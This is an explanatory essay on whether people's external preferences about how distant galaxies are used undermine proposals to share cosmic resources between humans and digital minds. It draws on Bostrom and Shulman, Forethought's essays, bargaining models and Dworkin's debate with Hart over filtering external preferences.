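# External preferences of living people about how the rest of the cosmos is used

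## The offer of a generous share, and the preferences it leaves out

Philosophers and researchers who study the long-term future have asked how a civilisation that starts from Earth should divide the matter and energy it could eventually reach in space. One proposal, called here the share compromise, gives people now alive a small fraction, enough to satisfy what they want for themselves, and leaves the rest for other ends, such as creating very large numbers of minds with very good lives. It appeals because even a small fraction of these resources would be enormous. But some people also care what happens to the rest. They may want it to stay wild, to contain no artificial minds, or not to be filled with artificial pleasure, and a longer or more comfortable life would not satisfy those preferences.

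Economists and political philosophers faced a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to the cosmos. People care about their neighbours' incomes, religion and sex lives as well as their own. Anyone who wants public decisions to reflect people's preferences has to decide how much weight, if any, to give to preferences about neighbours.

### What there is to divide

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) put the number of reachable stars at between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰, assuming that self-replicating probes can travel between galaxies at a fair fraction of the speed of light and that no other civilisation is out there. They suggest that these stars could support something like 10³⁵ biological human lives, or about 10⁵⁸ digital minds,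 over the remaining life of the universe. These figures are rough and depend on engineering that nobody has done yet, but the share compromise only requires that the total be vast compared with the number of people alive.

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may have experiences or interests that matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, assume that suitable machines could be conscious, and they list nine ways such minds might get more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Software is quick to copy. Fast hardware might let a mind live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. A designer could leave out the boredom and tolerance that cut human pleasures short. Digital minds may also need less energy. If, hypothetically, the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for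 a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, some respondents doubted that minds with over a thousand times the human capacity for welfare would appear within ten years of the first digital mind. Some also objected that comparing welfare across such different minds may be incoherent. This objection is weaker for digital minds that are built much like ours but are cheaper to run.

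Hedonium, the extreme case, is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. It would have no memory, curiosity or any other faculty that pleasure does not require. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay. Some people think a universe of hedonium would be good. According to an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, others take its undesirability as evidence that happiness is not the only thing worth wanting. Super-beneficiaries need not be hedonium, since Shulman and Bostrom also imagine digital minds with deep friendships, great knowledge and long, intricate projects.

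A satiable preference is one that a finite amount of resources can satisfy fully or almost fully. Preferences for food, shelter and medicine are mostly satiable. Bostrom and his co-authors give a modest example in which the world economy grows until 5% of its output can pay every human $40,000 a year and also provide excellent health care and entertainment. The economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which is about six doublings. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities, might make the economy much larger still.

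In a world that rich, Bostrom and colleagues argue, it may hardly matter whether those who control the wealth give away 0.1% of it or 10%, as long as they give something. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter used in mathematics for a very small quantity. They also argue that everyone alive should benefit, because the arrival of superintelligent AI would put everyone at risk, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of the technology. Fairness requires, in their view, that people who bear the risk receive part of the gain.

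### Policies A, B and C

Shulman and Bostrom state the compromise in its barest form by comparing three policies:

- **Policy A:** humans receive all resources.
- **Policy B:** super-beneficiaries receive all resources.
- **Policy C:** super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% and humans receive 0.01%.

A total utilitarian ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them. By that standard, policy C is about 99.99% as good as policy B. Let R be the total resources and v the well-being super-beneficiaries get from each unit. Policy B yields vR, and policy C yields 0.9999vR plus whatever well-being humans get from their share.

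Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, for an ordinary human, C may be at least 90% as desirable as A. They don't calculate this figure, but they reason that digital minds would make the world many orders of magnitude richer than it is today, so even one ten-thousandth of the total would be a fortune. On the lower estimate of reachable stars, a 0.01% share would be 10¹⁴ stars, or roughly 12,000 for each of eight billion people. Policy A would give each person ten thousand times as many, but someone who wants health, a long life and good company would have little use for the extra stars.

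So each side can have nearly all it wants. While the outcome is still open, both have reason to trade some chance of their favourite policy for a higher chance of C. Shulman and Bostrom add that C hedges against moral error and reflects the plurality of moral views. They expect the bargain to be harder to keep than to describe, since digital minds would come to outnumber humans and might outpace them.

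The 99.99% figure follows from the total utilitarian's own standard, but the 90% figure depends on what people happen to want. Under A, humans decide what happens to every reachable galaxy, including whether to settle it, leave it empty or use it for some project. Under C, they decide this for only 0.01% of the galaxies. A woman who cares only about how her own life goes loses almost nothing in moving from A to C. If she also cares what the galaxies contain, C may differ from A across 99.99% of them and from B across only 0.01%, so on that concern C is hardly better for her than B. How far below 90% she values C overall depends on how much she cares about the galaxies relative to her own life, and on whether she values getting part of what she wants there.

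Some purely self-regarding wants would upset the estimate as well. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes the examples of a person who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 and a person who wants to own ever more galaxies, like collector's items. If they really do value resources in strict proportion to the amount, C is worth only a ten-thousandth as much to them as A. Forethought treats these as exceptions, though. As people get richer, extra resources typically lose value quickly for self-interested ends, but slowly or not at all for altruistic or ideological ends. If that is right, growing wealth makes the problem of the rest more prominent, because people's wishes about the wider world remain unmet after they have what they want for themselves.

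### Preferences about the rest

The usual vocabulary for such wishes comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He defined a personal preference as one for a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an external preference as one about how goods and opportunities go to others (recounted in Chang 2000, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*). A white applicant to a law school that excludes black students may favour the exclusion because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. External preferences can also be kindly, as when someone wants her friends to prosper. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, later distinguished "impersonal" preferences, which concern things other than anyone's life or situation. His example in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) is Charles, who hopes that no species will ever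 die out, simply because he believes the world is worse for the loss. Many wishes about distant galaxies resemble Charles's hope. The term "external preference" can cover both kinds if it means any preference about what goods and opportunities others have, or about what is done with resources that others control. But Chang points out that if the "goods" a person enjoys include the satisfaction of her wishes about other people, every external preference becomes a personal one.

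The case for epsilon-magnanimity leaves out external preferences. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend it for values that have a little support, meet no direct opposition and compete with stronger values only for resources. Medicine for the poor qualifies because the usual objection to it is the cost. A wish that distant galaxies stay empty meets direct opposition from people who want to fill them. More wealth eases disagreements over who pays, but not over what should exist in a given place.

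Consider three people, each of whom would live very well on the share that policy C offers.

The hedonium objector thinks that a galaxy of featureless bliss would be a waste, or worse. She doesn't object to digital minds as such, and would be glad to see a galaxy full of musicians and mathematicians who run on computers. Her preference rules out only one use of the rest of the cosmos, but that is the use a total utilitarian who equates well-being with pleasure has most reason to choose.

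The preservationist wants space to stay human or natural. He is happy for people to settle other planets or leave them untouched forever, but he objects to anyone turning whole galaxies into computing hardware. His wish is closer to Charles's than to the law school applicant's, because he bears no one ill will and expects no benefit. He also asks for more than the hedonium objector does. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that digital minds yield far more welfare per unit of resources than biological ones, he will object to nearly every plan for getting the most welfare out of a galaxy. But a large reserve would give him part of what he wants.

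The prohibitionist wants nobody to make digital minds anywhere. She may believe that creating them is wrong in itself. She may fear that they would suffer unseen inside a processor, a danger that Bostrom and his co-authors take seriously. Or she may share a worry that Shulman and Bostrom attribute to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, that beings with stronger claims to resources than ours would leave us with a duty to hand over everything. A secure human share partly eases that last fear. It does nothing for her if she thinks that such minds should not exist, because even one in a remote galaxy would violate her preference. She also cannot have a share as generous as Policy C's 0.01% without digital minds, because on Shulman and Bostrom's account the wealth that makes it so generous comes from them.

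The compromise may not give these three people most of what they want, but that is not necessarily a fault in it. Every policy disappoints someone, and disappointment is not always grounds for complaint. Dworkin held that equality requires a community to give Charles an equal vote and an equal chance to speak, but not to compensate him for each lost species. Still, one reason to favor the share compromise is that people with very different values could accept it, and that reason is weaker if many of them would reject it.

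There are four main positions. The first is that a compromise can meet most external preferences with little sacrifice, for instance by keeping the region near Earth for familiar human purposes and leaving distant galaxies to more exotic ones, as in the essay *Stratified Utopia*. The second is that external preferences should not count because, as Dworkin argues, counting them lets a person's share depend on what others think of her or of how she lives. Welfarists, who rank outcomes only by how well off individuals are, can reply with a third, that a wish about distant galaxies counts like any other preference, in proportion to its strength. The fourth treats the objection to hedonium as a moral claim, to be judged by the arguments for it and not by how many people share it.

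## The view that most external preferences can be met cheaply

People who care about the rest of the cosmos don't all care about the same parts of it, which is the main reason a compromise that shares it out could work. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, August 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a society where most people hold common-sense moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, while the utilitarians settle all the other reachable galaxies and run them for the greatest total well-being. Each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine, and the utilitarians could get theirs by trade even if they were a small minority.

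The utilitarians would give up very little by leaving the Milky Way to humans. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, put the number of stars in the Milky Way at 10¹¹ to 10¹², which is between a billionth and a millionth of the reachable stars estimated by Bostrom and his co-authors. Policy C, which gives humans 0.01%, would take at least a hundred times as much from the utilitarians. Baum and Owe report that Bostrom suggested a similar division in 2014, with almost the entire accessible universe turned into hedonium and the Milky Way kept for humans and other life from Earth.

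Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views "resource-compatible" when some use of the same resources would almost fully satisfy both, even if the best use according to one view is mostly worthless according to the other. People can find such a use by dividing up places, as in the Milky Way example, or by creating what the essay calls a hybrid good. For example, someone who values only bliss and someone who values mainly wisdom could agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

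Hybrid goods matter most for the hedonium objector, whose galaxy of digital musicians and mathematicians could be one. Her opponent is an impartialist, someone who values good outcomes equally wherever and for whomever they occur, and he also thinks that pleasure is the only good. If the musicians enjoy 95% as much pleasure per unit of resources as hedonium would, he can satisfy her by giving up 5% of the pleasure those resources could produce. If they enjoy only 1% as much, he would have to give up nearly all of it, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

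### Near resources for everyday values, distant ones for unusual values

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay from October 2025, develops the division by place. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and going to parties, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total well-being. Mundane values tend to gain little from resources beyond a human scale. They favour the near future, and they concern physical things, not just patterns that a computer could reproduce. Someone with exotic values always wants more resources, doesn't mind waiting for them, and doesn't mind whether a good life is biological or digital.

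The essay describes a cosmos arranged in shells around the Earth. At the centre, people still drive to ordinary jobs, but factory farming and extreme poverty are gone. Further out are lives that last for centuries, then mechanical bodies, simulated worlds and minds that are not human in any meaningful sense. In the outermost shells, matter is arranged for the greatest welfare, or for ideals that nobody today could understand. Reaching these shells would take billions of years, which suits the people who want matter used in these ways.

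This arrangement's moral appeal comes from what the essay calls the Nothing-To-Mourn Principle: the best future should contain no loss that anyone would mourn. A total utilitarian who gets 99% of the cosmos has 99% of what he wants, and the essay estimates that someone with everyday values who keeps the other 1% also gets 99% of what they want. The principle also counts against dividing the cosmos by time instead of space. If everyday values governed all of it for a million years and then gave way, somebody's descendants would eventually face conversion into hedonium, and every sacred site would be lost too.

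*Stratified Utopia* also asks how likely such a future is, and gives rough probabilities for four premises:

- Resources go to whoever values them most, whether through markets, war, negotiation or the decision of a single ruler (75%).
- Everyday and unusual values have comparable influence when the division takes place (50%).
- People with everyday values and people with unusual ones still want different resources at that point (45%).
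- The division lasts (30%).

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%, and they would come to only about 11% if the third premise were certain. The lowest is for whether anyone could enforce an agreement over cosmic timescales, which has little to do with what people want. The third premise is the one that bears on external preferences, and its probability is 45%. Even an author who finds the arrangement attractive therefore thinks it more likely than not that the two sets of values will compete for the same resources by the time anyone divides them.

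The essay gives reasons on both sides. Some attachments are to particular places, such as Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges, and a replica in another galaxy would not satisfy them. The cosmos might also be divided before people's values have had time to change. But people might simply tell AI systems to make them as rich as possible, and the systems would then compete for galaxies their owners had never wanted. Long contact with AI might also persuade people that nothing is special about here and now, or teach them to care about digital minds. Competition for status seems less of a danger, because people show off with expensive things rather than heavy ones, and the scarce land near Earth would be the expensive part.

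The author also reports from introspection that the part of them that enjoys weekend parties would not be pleased to learn that the universe is ten times larger than expected, or sad to learn that it is a tenth of the size. This is good evidence that party-goers don't want more galaxies for themselves, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to what other people do with galaxies. The author is not sure what everyday values would have people do with distant galaxies, but the preservationist is sure that he wants them left alone.

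A commenter objected that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative". One person may see the natural world as full of suffering, while another thinks that life in an environment run entirely by AI would be a kind of torture. Each would regard the other's region as worse than nothing, so dividing the territory would not satisfy them.

The author replied that compatibility is a claim about the values people actually hold, and that such conflicts seem rare. People who think nature contains mostly suffering, such as Brian Tomasik, usually care about suffering in proportion to its amount, so distant galaxies matter far more to them than Earth does. The author had no good answer for someone whose overriding wish is that there be no suffering on Earth. The author thought rival claims to holy places were a more common problem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple in Jerusalem,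 and others would mourn if rebuilding it meant destroying the Al-Aqsa Mosque.

The commenter answered that the main thing to establish was that such conflicts are rare. The reply also leaves out important cases like the prohibitionist's. It considers people with unusual values who make demands on the Earth, but she may live an ordinary life on Earth and make demands about how every other galaxy is used, so moving the digital minds further away would not satisfy her.

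### What each kind of preference would cost

The cost of satisfying a wish about the rest of the cosmos depends less on how strongly someone holds it than on its structure.

Among the preferences that require anyone to give up resources, those about nearby places require the least. Baum and Owe propose preserving the Earth and its surroundings for the life that exists here, while a future civilisation remakes everything else to contain as much moral value as possible. Baum's *Research Publications* lists a journal version in *Futures*, dated April 2026. If the preserved region were only the Solar System, impartialists would lose one star. People on Earth would lose little of what they have now, since life from Earth has done almost nothing beyond the Solar System except send out five probes and observe the light that reaches us. But they would lose the chance to spread further, and perhaps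 some of their astronomy.

People who share the nearby region may still disagree about how to use it. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, argue that humanity should use at most one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials while economic growth remains exponential. Their main reason is prudence. If use grows by 3.5% a year, it doubles every 20 years, so an economy that has reached one-eighth has only three doublings, or 60 years, before it runs out of materials. They calculate that reaching one-eighth would take about 400 years.

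The limit is generous, since an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's estimated iron ore reserves. It applies to the total rather than to each planet or moon, so people could protect the places they care about most. The rule would restrict anyone who wants to mine beyond the limit, but it would take nothing from whoever settles the distant galaxies.

Keeping a portion of the cosmos the way someone wants takes only that portion away from other uses. Baum and Owe describe preserves scattered through the settled cosmos like the holes in Swiss cheese, each protecting a planet with its own inhabitants or some other special value. If a preservationist would be content with one galaxy in every thousand left wild, the impartialist gives up 0.1% of the galaxies. That is ten times the human share in policy C, but it leaves the impartialist with almost everything.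 The same reserves would serve everyone else who wants wild galaxies.

The preservationist is much harder to satisfy if he wants as much as possible left wild, because he and the impartialist then compete for every star. An equal division would leave each of them half satisfied. Baum and Owe discuss a view of this kind, on which natural processes have moral value even where there is no life, because they created everything that exists. They doubt that it justifies preserving the whole cosmos. They argue that it would be almost unthinkable to turn the Earth into another dead planet, and that it seems clearly good to turn dead planets into Earths. This is a reason to think the preservationist is wrong, but it does nothing to satisfy his preference.

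Forethought is also pessimistic about trade between people who all want resources without limit. Hybrid goods, which combine what two views value, could help in principle, but if each view's best use of a galaxy is highly specific, a mixture will probably have little value on either view. People whose views seem similar may have the least to gain from trade. For example, two people who think worship matters most but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

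A preference about the whole cosmos can still be easy to satisfy in places where nobody else minds. The essay *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* starts from three people who share an apartment, two of whom want it red and one blue. They would do better to paint one third blue, where the person who wants blue spends most of their time, than to paint everything purple, which would please nobody. The essay applies the same idea to the universe, where groups would shape their own regions. It also allows weaker preferences about the whole universe, which may influence a region if the people in charge of it are indifferent, but not if they object.

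Under this rule, if two designs for a galaxy produce equal welfare and the hedonium objector prefers one of them, the impartialist should choose hers, because he loses nothing by doing so. But the rule doesn't help her when hedonium produces even slightly more of what he values.

Nobody can partly satisfy a strict wish that something exist nowhere. How much other people lose when the wish is fully satisfied depends on how much they want the thing. Shulman and Bostrom would include measures against creating superhumanly bad lives in any consensus policy, since humans can thrive without creating such lives and doing so is wrong on many moral views. If hedonium were banned, people who want it would lose the difference in value between hedonium and the next best use of the resources. A ban on digital minds could eliminate practically everything an impartialist values. Based on figures from Bostrom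 and his co-authors, such a ban would prevent about 10²³ lives for each one that remained possible.

Some people may only want to avoid knowing what happens far away. *Stratified Utopia* proposes "firewalls" that stop information from flowing inward from the outer shells. These would keep strange news from making ordinary life feel trivial and block outside arguments or offers that might change people's values. Firewalls would take almost nothing from the outer galaxies. However, they would not satisfy the hedonium objector, because she wants there to be no hedonium and a firewall would only keep her from hearing about it.

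Firewalls also have a drawback for the people inside. The essay accepts that, by most standards of welfare, these people would lead worse lives than people further out, and they wouldn't know they had an alternative. It suggests moving them to an outer shell when they die, provided they would endorse this on reflection.

### How much concern for the rest fits the 90% estimate

A simple formula shows how much concern for the rest of the cosmos is consistent with Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that an ordinary human may find policy C at least 90% as desirable as policy A:

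Satisfaction = (1 − w)P + wE

Here P is a person's satisfaction with her own share, E is her satisfaction with what happens to the rest, and w is the weight she puts on the rest. All three run from 0 to 1. Suppose policy A gives her everything she wants on both counts, so her overall satisfaction is 1. Under policy C, P = 0.99, but other people use the rest in ways she entirely rejects, so E = 0. Her overall satisfaction is then 0.99(1 − w), which is at least 0.9 only if w is at most 1 − 0.9/0.99, or about 9%.

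A person who puts a quarter of the weight on how the rest of the cosmos is used is 74% satisfied with policy C. If she puts half the weight on it, she is only 49.5% satisfied, and she would rather toss a coin between A and B than accept C, even though B gives humans nothing and would leave her with 0% satisfaction. This undermines Shulman and Bostrom's case for trading chances of A and B for C.

The limit on w rises quickly if the compromise gives her some of what she wants elsewhere. With E = 0.5, the limit is about 18%. With E = 0.9 there is no limit, since she will be at least 90% satisfied whatever weight she puts on the rest. Reserves and hybrid goods might raise E that far for many people. For the prohibitionist, E stays at 0, so the estimate holds only if she cares little about the rest. Surveys would have to establish how many people have a w below 9%.

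### How a bargain would divide the galaxies

The formula takes the division of resources as given, but people could negotiate over it. *Stratified Utopia* includes a small model of such a negotiation between a side with everyday values and a side with unusual ones. Let x be the portion of near resources that goes to the unusual side, and y the portion of distant resources. The scores, with one number in the model replaced by a letter k, are:

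- Everyday side: 100(1 − x) + k(1 − y)
- Unusual side: x + 100y

The essay sets k at 1, so the everyday side cares a hundred times as much about all the near resources as about all the distant ones. If the negotiation fails, each side keeps half of everything and scores 50.5.

The Nash bargain is a rule for predicting or recommending a deal. Each side's gain from a deal is how much better it does than it would with no deal, and the rule selects the deal for which the two gains multiplied together are largest. A deal that gives one side no gain has a product of zero, so the rule avoids very lopsided outcomes. It also doesn't require comparing the two sides' happiness, because doubling all of one side's gains would double every product and leave the selected deal unchanged.

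At k = 1, the winning deal gives the everyday side everything near and the unusual side everything distant. Each side scores 100, a gain of 49.5, and the product of the two gains is about 2,450. Either side would score at most 101 if it took the whole cosmos.

External preferences enter through k. A larger k means that the everyday side cares more about keeping distant resources out of the other side's hands. For values of k up to 100, the everyday side still keeps everything near, so x = 0 and the product of the gains is:

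(50 + k/2 − ky)(100y − 50.5)

This is largest when y = 0.5025 + 25/k. Since y can't exceed 1, the unusual side gets all the distant resources until k passes about 50. At k = 80, y is 0.5025 + 0.3125, or 81.5%. The table shows each side's score as a percentage of its maximum.

| k | Everyday side's weight on distant resources | Distant resources going to unusual side | Everyday side's satisfaction | Unusual side's satisfaction |
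|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 9% | 100% | 91% | 99% |
| 50 | 33% | 100% | 67% | 99% |
| 80 | 44% | 81.5% | 64% | 81% |
| 100 | 50% | 75% | 62% | 75% |

The everyday side becomes less satisfied long before the division changes. At k = 50, it puts a third of its total weight on distant galaxies and gets none of them. It still accepts the division because it values the nearby resources so highly and would be only 50% satisfied with no deal. So the two sides can still agree to the essay's division well after that division stops giving both of them nearly everything they want.

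The result also depends on the bargaining rule. *Stratified Utopia* states that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get, leads to the same division as the Nash bargain. This is true at k = 1, but under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule the unusual side loses some distant resources at any higher k, keeping about 96% of them at k = 10 and 78% at k = 80.

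The timing of an agreement may matter as much as its rule. Forethought points out that people who bargain now might get most of what they want from satiable goods, but once they are very rich, their remaining wishes may be much harder to satisfy. Impartialists would therefore have to give up less in an early agreement, though partly because the other side would be negotiating while it was still poor.

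The model fits the preservationist better than the prohibitionist, because it gives the everyday side some credit for each distant galaxy it keeps. An everyday side made up of prohibitionists would get the k points only if the other side received no distant resources at all, and so couldn't use them to make digital minds. The equal split that follows a failed negotiation already loses them those points. The unusual side would never agree to a deal that restored them, since it would then score at most 1.

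The prohibitionists therefore lose nothing more by giving up every distant galaxy, and at k = 80 they give up all of them in the Nash bargain, unless threats or outside trades change the starting point. They get 100 of a possible 180 points, or 56%, while preservationists who care just as much about the distant galaxies get 64% and keep nearly a fifth of them.

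## The view that external preferences should not count

The hedonium objector, the preservationist and the prohibitionist are a problem for the share compromise only if their wishes about other people's galaxies count. Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument that officials should ignore such wishes when working out what is best for a community. If he is right, officials should count a person who gets 99% of what she wants for herself as 99% satisfied, however much she hates what happens elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom's 90% estimate for policy C would then hold for anyone whose wants for herself are satiable.

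A preference filter is a rule that leaves certain kinds of preference out of a social decision. The political theorist Robert Goodin, whose work Chang draws on, calls this "laundering preferences". Dworkin's filter removes kind preferences as well as malicious ones, while a narrower filter might remove only the malicious ones.

### The segregated law school

Dworkin published the argument in The New York Review of Books in February 1976 and repeated it, largely in the same words, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He wanted to explain the moral difference between two law school rejections. In the 1940s the University of Texas rejected Sweatt, a black applicant, because state law reserved the school for whites. In the 1970s the University of Washington rejected DeFunis, whose grades and test scores would have won him a place if he had belonged to one of the minority groups the school favoured.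 Dworkin thought that only Sweatt had been wronged, though many people thought that anyone who condemned the first decision had to condemn the second.

He starts by distinguishing equal treatment, which means giving everyone the same amount of something, such as one vote each, from treating people as equals, which means showing them the same concern and respect. Showing equal concern sometimes requires giving people unequal amounts. If one child is dying of a disease that only makes the other uncomfortable, a parent who tosses a coin for the last dose of medicine does not show equal concern. Neither applicant had a right to a place at law school, but each had a right to have the school take his interests as seriously as anyone else's. A school that does so may still reject him if the community gains enough from its policy.

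This seems to give Texas a defence. Dworkin imagines an unprejudiced admissions committee. It notices that commercial law firms would lose clients if they hired black lawyers, and that former students would stop giving money if the school admitted a black student. The committee might conclude that segregation makes the community better off overall, even after fully counting the harm to black applicants.

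Dworkin replies by asking how the committee measures "better off". A preference utilitarian tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible, giving stronger ones more weight, which appears to treat everyone as an equal. If a town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre but not both, it builds whichever the residents want more, without judging whose taste is better. But the result depends on which preferences are counted.

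To put numbers on Dworkin's example, suppose that 45 of a town's 100 residents want the theatre for their own use and 40 want the pool, all with equal strength. The other 15 would use neither but think plays are immoral. If officials count only personal preferences, the theatre wins 45 to 40. If they add the other 15 residents' external preferences, the pool wins 55 to 45, and the theatregoers lose because of what their neighbours think of them.

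The result is the same if the 15 have nothing against plays but admire swimmers. Each swimmer then benefits from his own preference and from somebody else's on his behalf, which Dworkin called a form of double counting. Either way, people's chances of getting what they want depend on how much others like or respect them. Dworkin concluded that a utilitarian who cares about equality should count only personal preferences.

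A white student's preference for white classmates seems personal, since he wants a certain kind of company for himself. Dworkin calls it "parasitic" on an external preference, because it often comes from contempt for black people. Much the same is true of the clients and donors in the Texas committee's argument. Where prejudice is so common that nobody can separate personal from external preferences, Dworkin thinks no utilitarian argument for putting the despised group at a disadvantage can be fair. Washington could instead defend its policy by arguing that a more equal society is more just, whatever most people prefer.

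A reader, Michael Winger, objected that welfare programmes and charity also depend on external preferences. In his reply, which The New York Review of Books printed that July, Dworkin said there is nothing wrong with having external preferences, and nobody could be a liberal without some. He objected only to treating their popularity as a justification. If fairness requires a welfare programme, it does so just as much where most voters oppose the programme, although the programme is then less likely to pass.

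The hedonium objector may therefore argue, campaign and vote for a ban, but on Dworkin's view she may not cite the number of people who share her distaste as a reason why a ban would be just. The filter also doesn't guarantee that people will accept the outcome. If a billion people object to what the share compromise allows in distant galaxies, they can still refuse to sign it.

### Sarah and the Nazi

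Dworkin gave the argument a different basis in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), which he reprinted in 1985 as *Do We Have a Right to Pornography?* He asked whether a government may ban pornography that people read at home if a ban would satisfy more preferences overall. He answered that people have a right to moral independence, meaning that nobody should lose goods, opportunities or liberties just because others think his ideas about how to live his own life are ignoble or wrong.

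To show why a utilitarian should accept this right, he describes a community that includes a woman called Sarah. A constitution that counted her preferences twice would be plainly unacceptable. He then supposes that the constitution counts everyone equally, but that a surprising number of people love Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If officials give weight to that wish, Sarah will get much more than she otherwise would, and the neutral constitution will work much like the unacceptable one.

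A utilitarian has an obvious answer. Officials need not agree that Sarah deserves double weight. They only take into account that many people think so and will be disappointed. Dworkin tests this answer on a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews to have fewer, because of who they are. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A utilitarian believes that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, and that justice provides no other ground for denying people what they want.
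2. The Nazi believes that some people's preferences deserve less weight because of who those people are.
3. The utilitarian must therefore think that the Nazi's view is false and that officials should try to defeat it.
4. But officials who count the Nazi's political preference must try to fulfil it as energetically as they would any other preference of the same strength.
5. They can't do both.

Ordinary tastes create no such conflict. A utilitarian can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like push-pin, a simple game, because neither taste is a theory of what people are entitled to. The Nazi's preference is such a theory, so Dworkin says that it competes with utilitarianism for the same logical space. He says the same of the preferences of Sarah's admirers, even if they act from affection and have no theory about her. He also says it of the preferences of people who want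 to ban pornography because they find other people's sexual tastes degrading.

Dworkin was working out what else supporters of utilitarianism have to accept, not endorsing it, and he doubted that any familiar version of it was the best political theory. His argument therefore applies to people who would decide how to use the cosmos by adding up preferences. Someone who would decide in another way needs a separate reason to ignore the preservationist.

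### Does the filter shortchange the people who care?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that Dworkin's approach would cause miscounting rather than prevent it. He pointed out in 1979 that including external preferences doesn't count anyone's preference twice. The swimmer has one preference and his admirer has another, so officials who discard the admirer's preference undercount the admirer. C. Edwin Baker, a law professor, had made a similar point the year before and called discarding such preferences "half counting".

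Dworkin replied that this would be a fair complaint about votes. A woman who uses her only vote to help Sarah has none left for herself, so officials who threw it away would cheat her. But preferences don't run out. If she reports a wish about Sarah as well as her wishes for herself, she gains influence without weakening her other wishes. Without the wish about Sarah, she has as much influence as someone who never cared about Sarah. Dworkin added that he had meant the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it. The phrase could not serve as an argument anyway, because, as Chang observes, counting external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they should not count.

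Dworkin's reply about votes works only if officials add up the raw intensities of people's preferences with no limit per person. Suppose they instead give each person the same total weight to spread over everything she cares about, and a woman puts half of hers on distant galaxies and half on her own share. If officials discard her preferences about the galaxies, she counts for half as much as a neighbour who cares only about himself. They could correct this by scaling her remaining preferences up to full weight, but they would then be treating her as more selfish than she is.

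Hart also denied that a minority is insulted when it loses a liberty in a utilitarian count. He thought the count implies only that its members are too few, not that they are inferior. Dworkin thought that whether this was an insult depended on what the majority wanted. If homosexuality led to violent crime, a ban would put the majority's safety first, though Dworkin called that hypothesis incredible. If a ban wins only because officials count the majority's disgust, the minority suffers because other people find its members' lives disgusting.

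Hart then pointed to England's 1967 repeal of its laws against homosexual relationships. He suggested that the disinterested preferences of heterosexual liberals had been decisive, and asked whose right to equality was violated by counting those preferences. Dworkin answered that the reformers had not offered their own numbers as a reason for reform. He argued that the case for reform would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had supported it, though Parliament would not then have acted.

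### Is the Nazi's preference really a contradiction?

Chang accepts Dworkin's filter but not the claim that a utilitarian contradicts herself by counting political preferences. A utilitarian can believe that a rival theory is false, argue against it, and think she ought to give weight to the wishes of people who still believe it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two scholars of law and economics, for example, reject fairness as a principle for judging laws but count people's "tastes for fairness" along with their other tastes.

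A note in *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) raises a similar doubt. If the Nazi's theory of justice won a utilitarian count, it would win for utilitarian reasons, which the Nazi rejects, and his claim that the theory is true would play no part in the result. This outcome would be terrible but not logically contradictory.

In Chang's view, Dworkin's point shows only that the utilitarian ends up in an awkward position. She becomes partly a political pollster, and if enough people hold a belief she thinks is false, she must sacrifice other people's interests to it. That is a good reason to want some kind of filter, but it does not prove that counting external preferences is incoherent.

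The logical-space argument also excludes too many preferences. Every moral theory that conflicts with utilitarianism competes with it for the same logical space. John Rawls's theory of justice, which is strongly egalitarian, conflicts with utilitarianism, so the argument would exclude preferences based on Rawls's theory along with the Nazi's. Baker proposed a narrower filter that removes external preferences only when they deny people's equal worth. But someone can believe that men and women have equal worth and still want to keep women out of certain jobs on moral grounds, and Baker's filter might not remove that preference.

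In another respect the argument covers too little, because a man can feel more sympathy for people like himself without holding any theory about what they deserve. Chang would exclude his sympathies for a different reason. If the point of utilitarianism is to give everyone's interests equal weight, an impartial observer would not want partiality towards some people to influence the result.

The philosopher Eric Rakowski objected that a utilitarianism that ignores external preferences abandons the idea that motivates it. One idea that motivates utilitarianism is that the right principles are those that self-interested people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Such people might well want all their wishes to count. Chang replies that utilitarians can start from equal concern and respect instead. On that approach, people can see that contempt should carry no weight without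 knowing who they will be.

### From malice to every external preference

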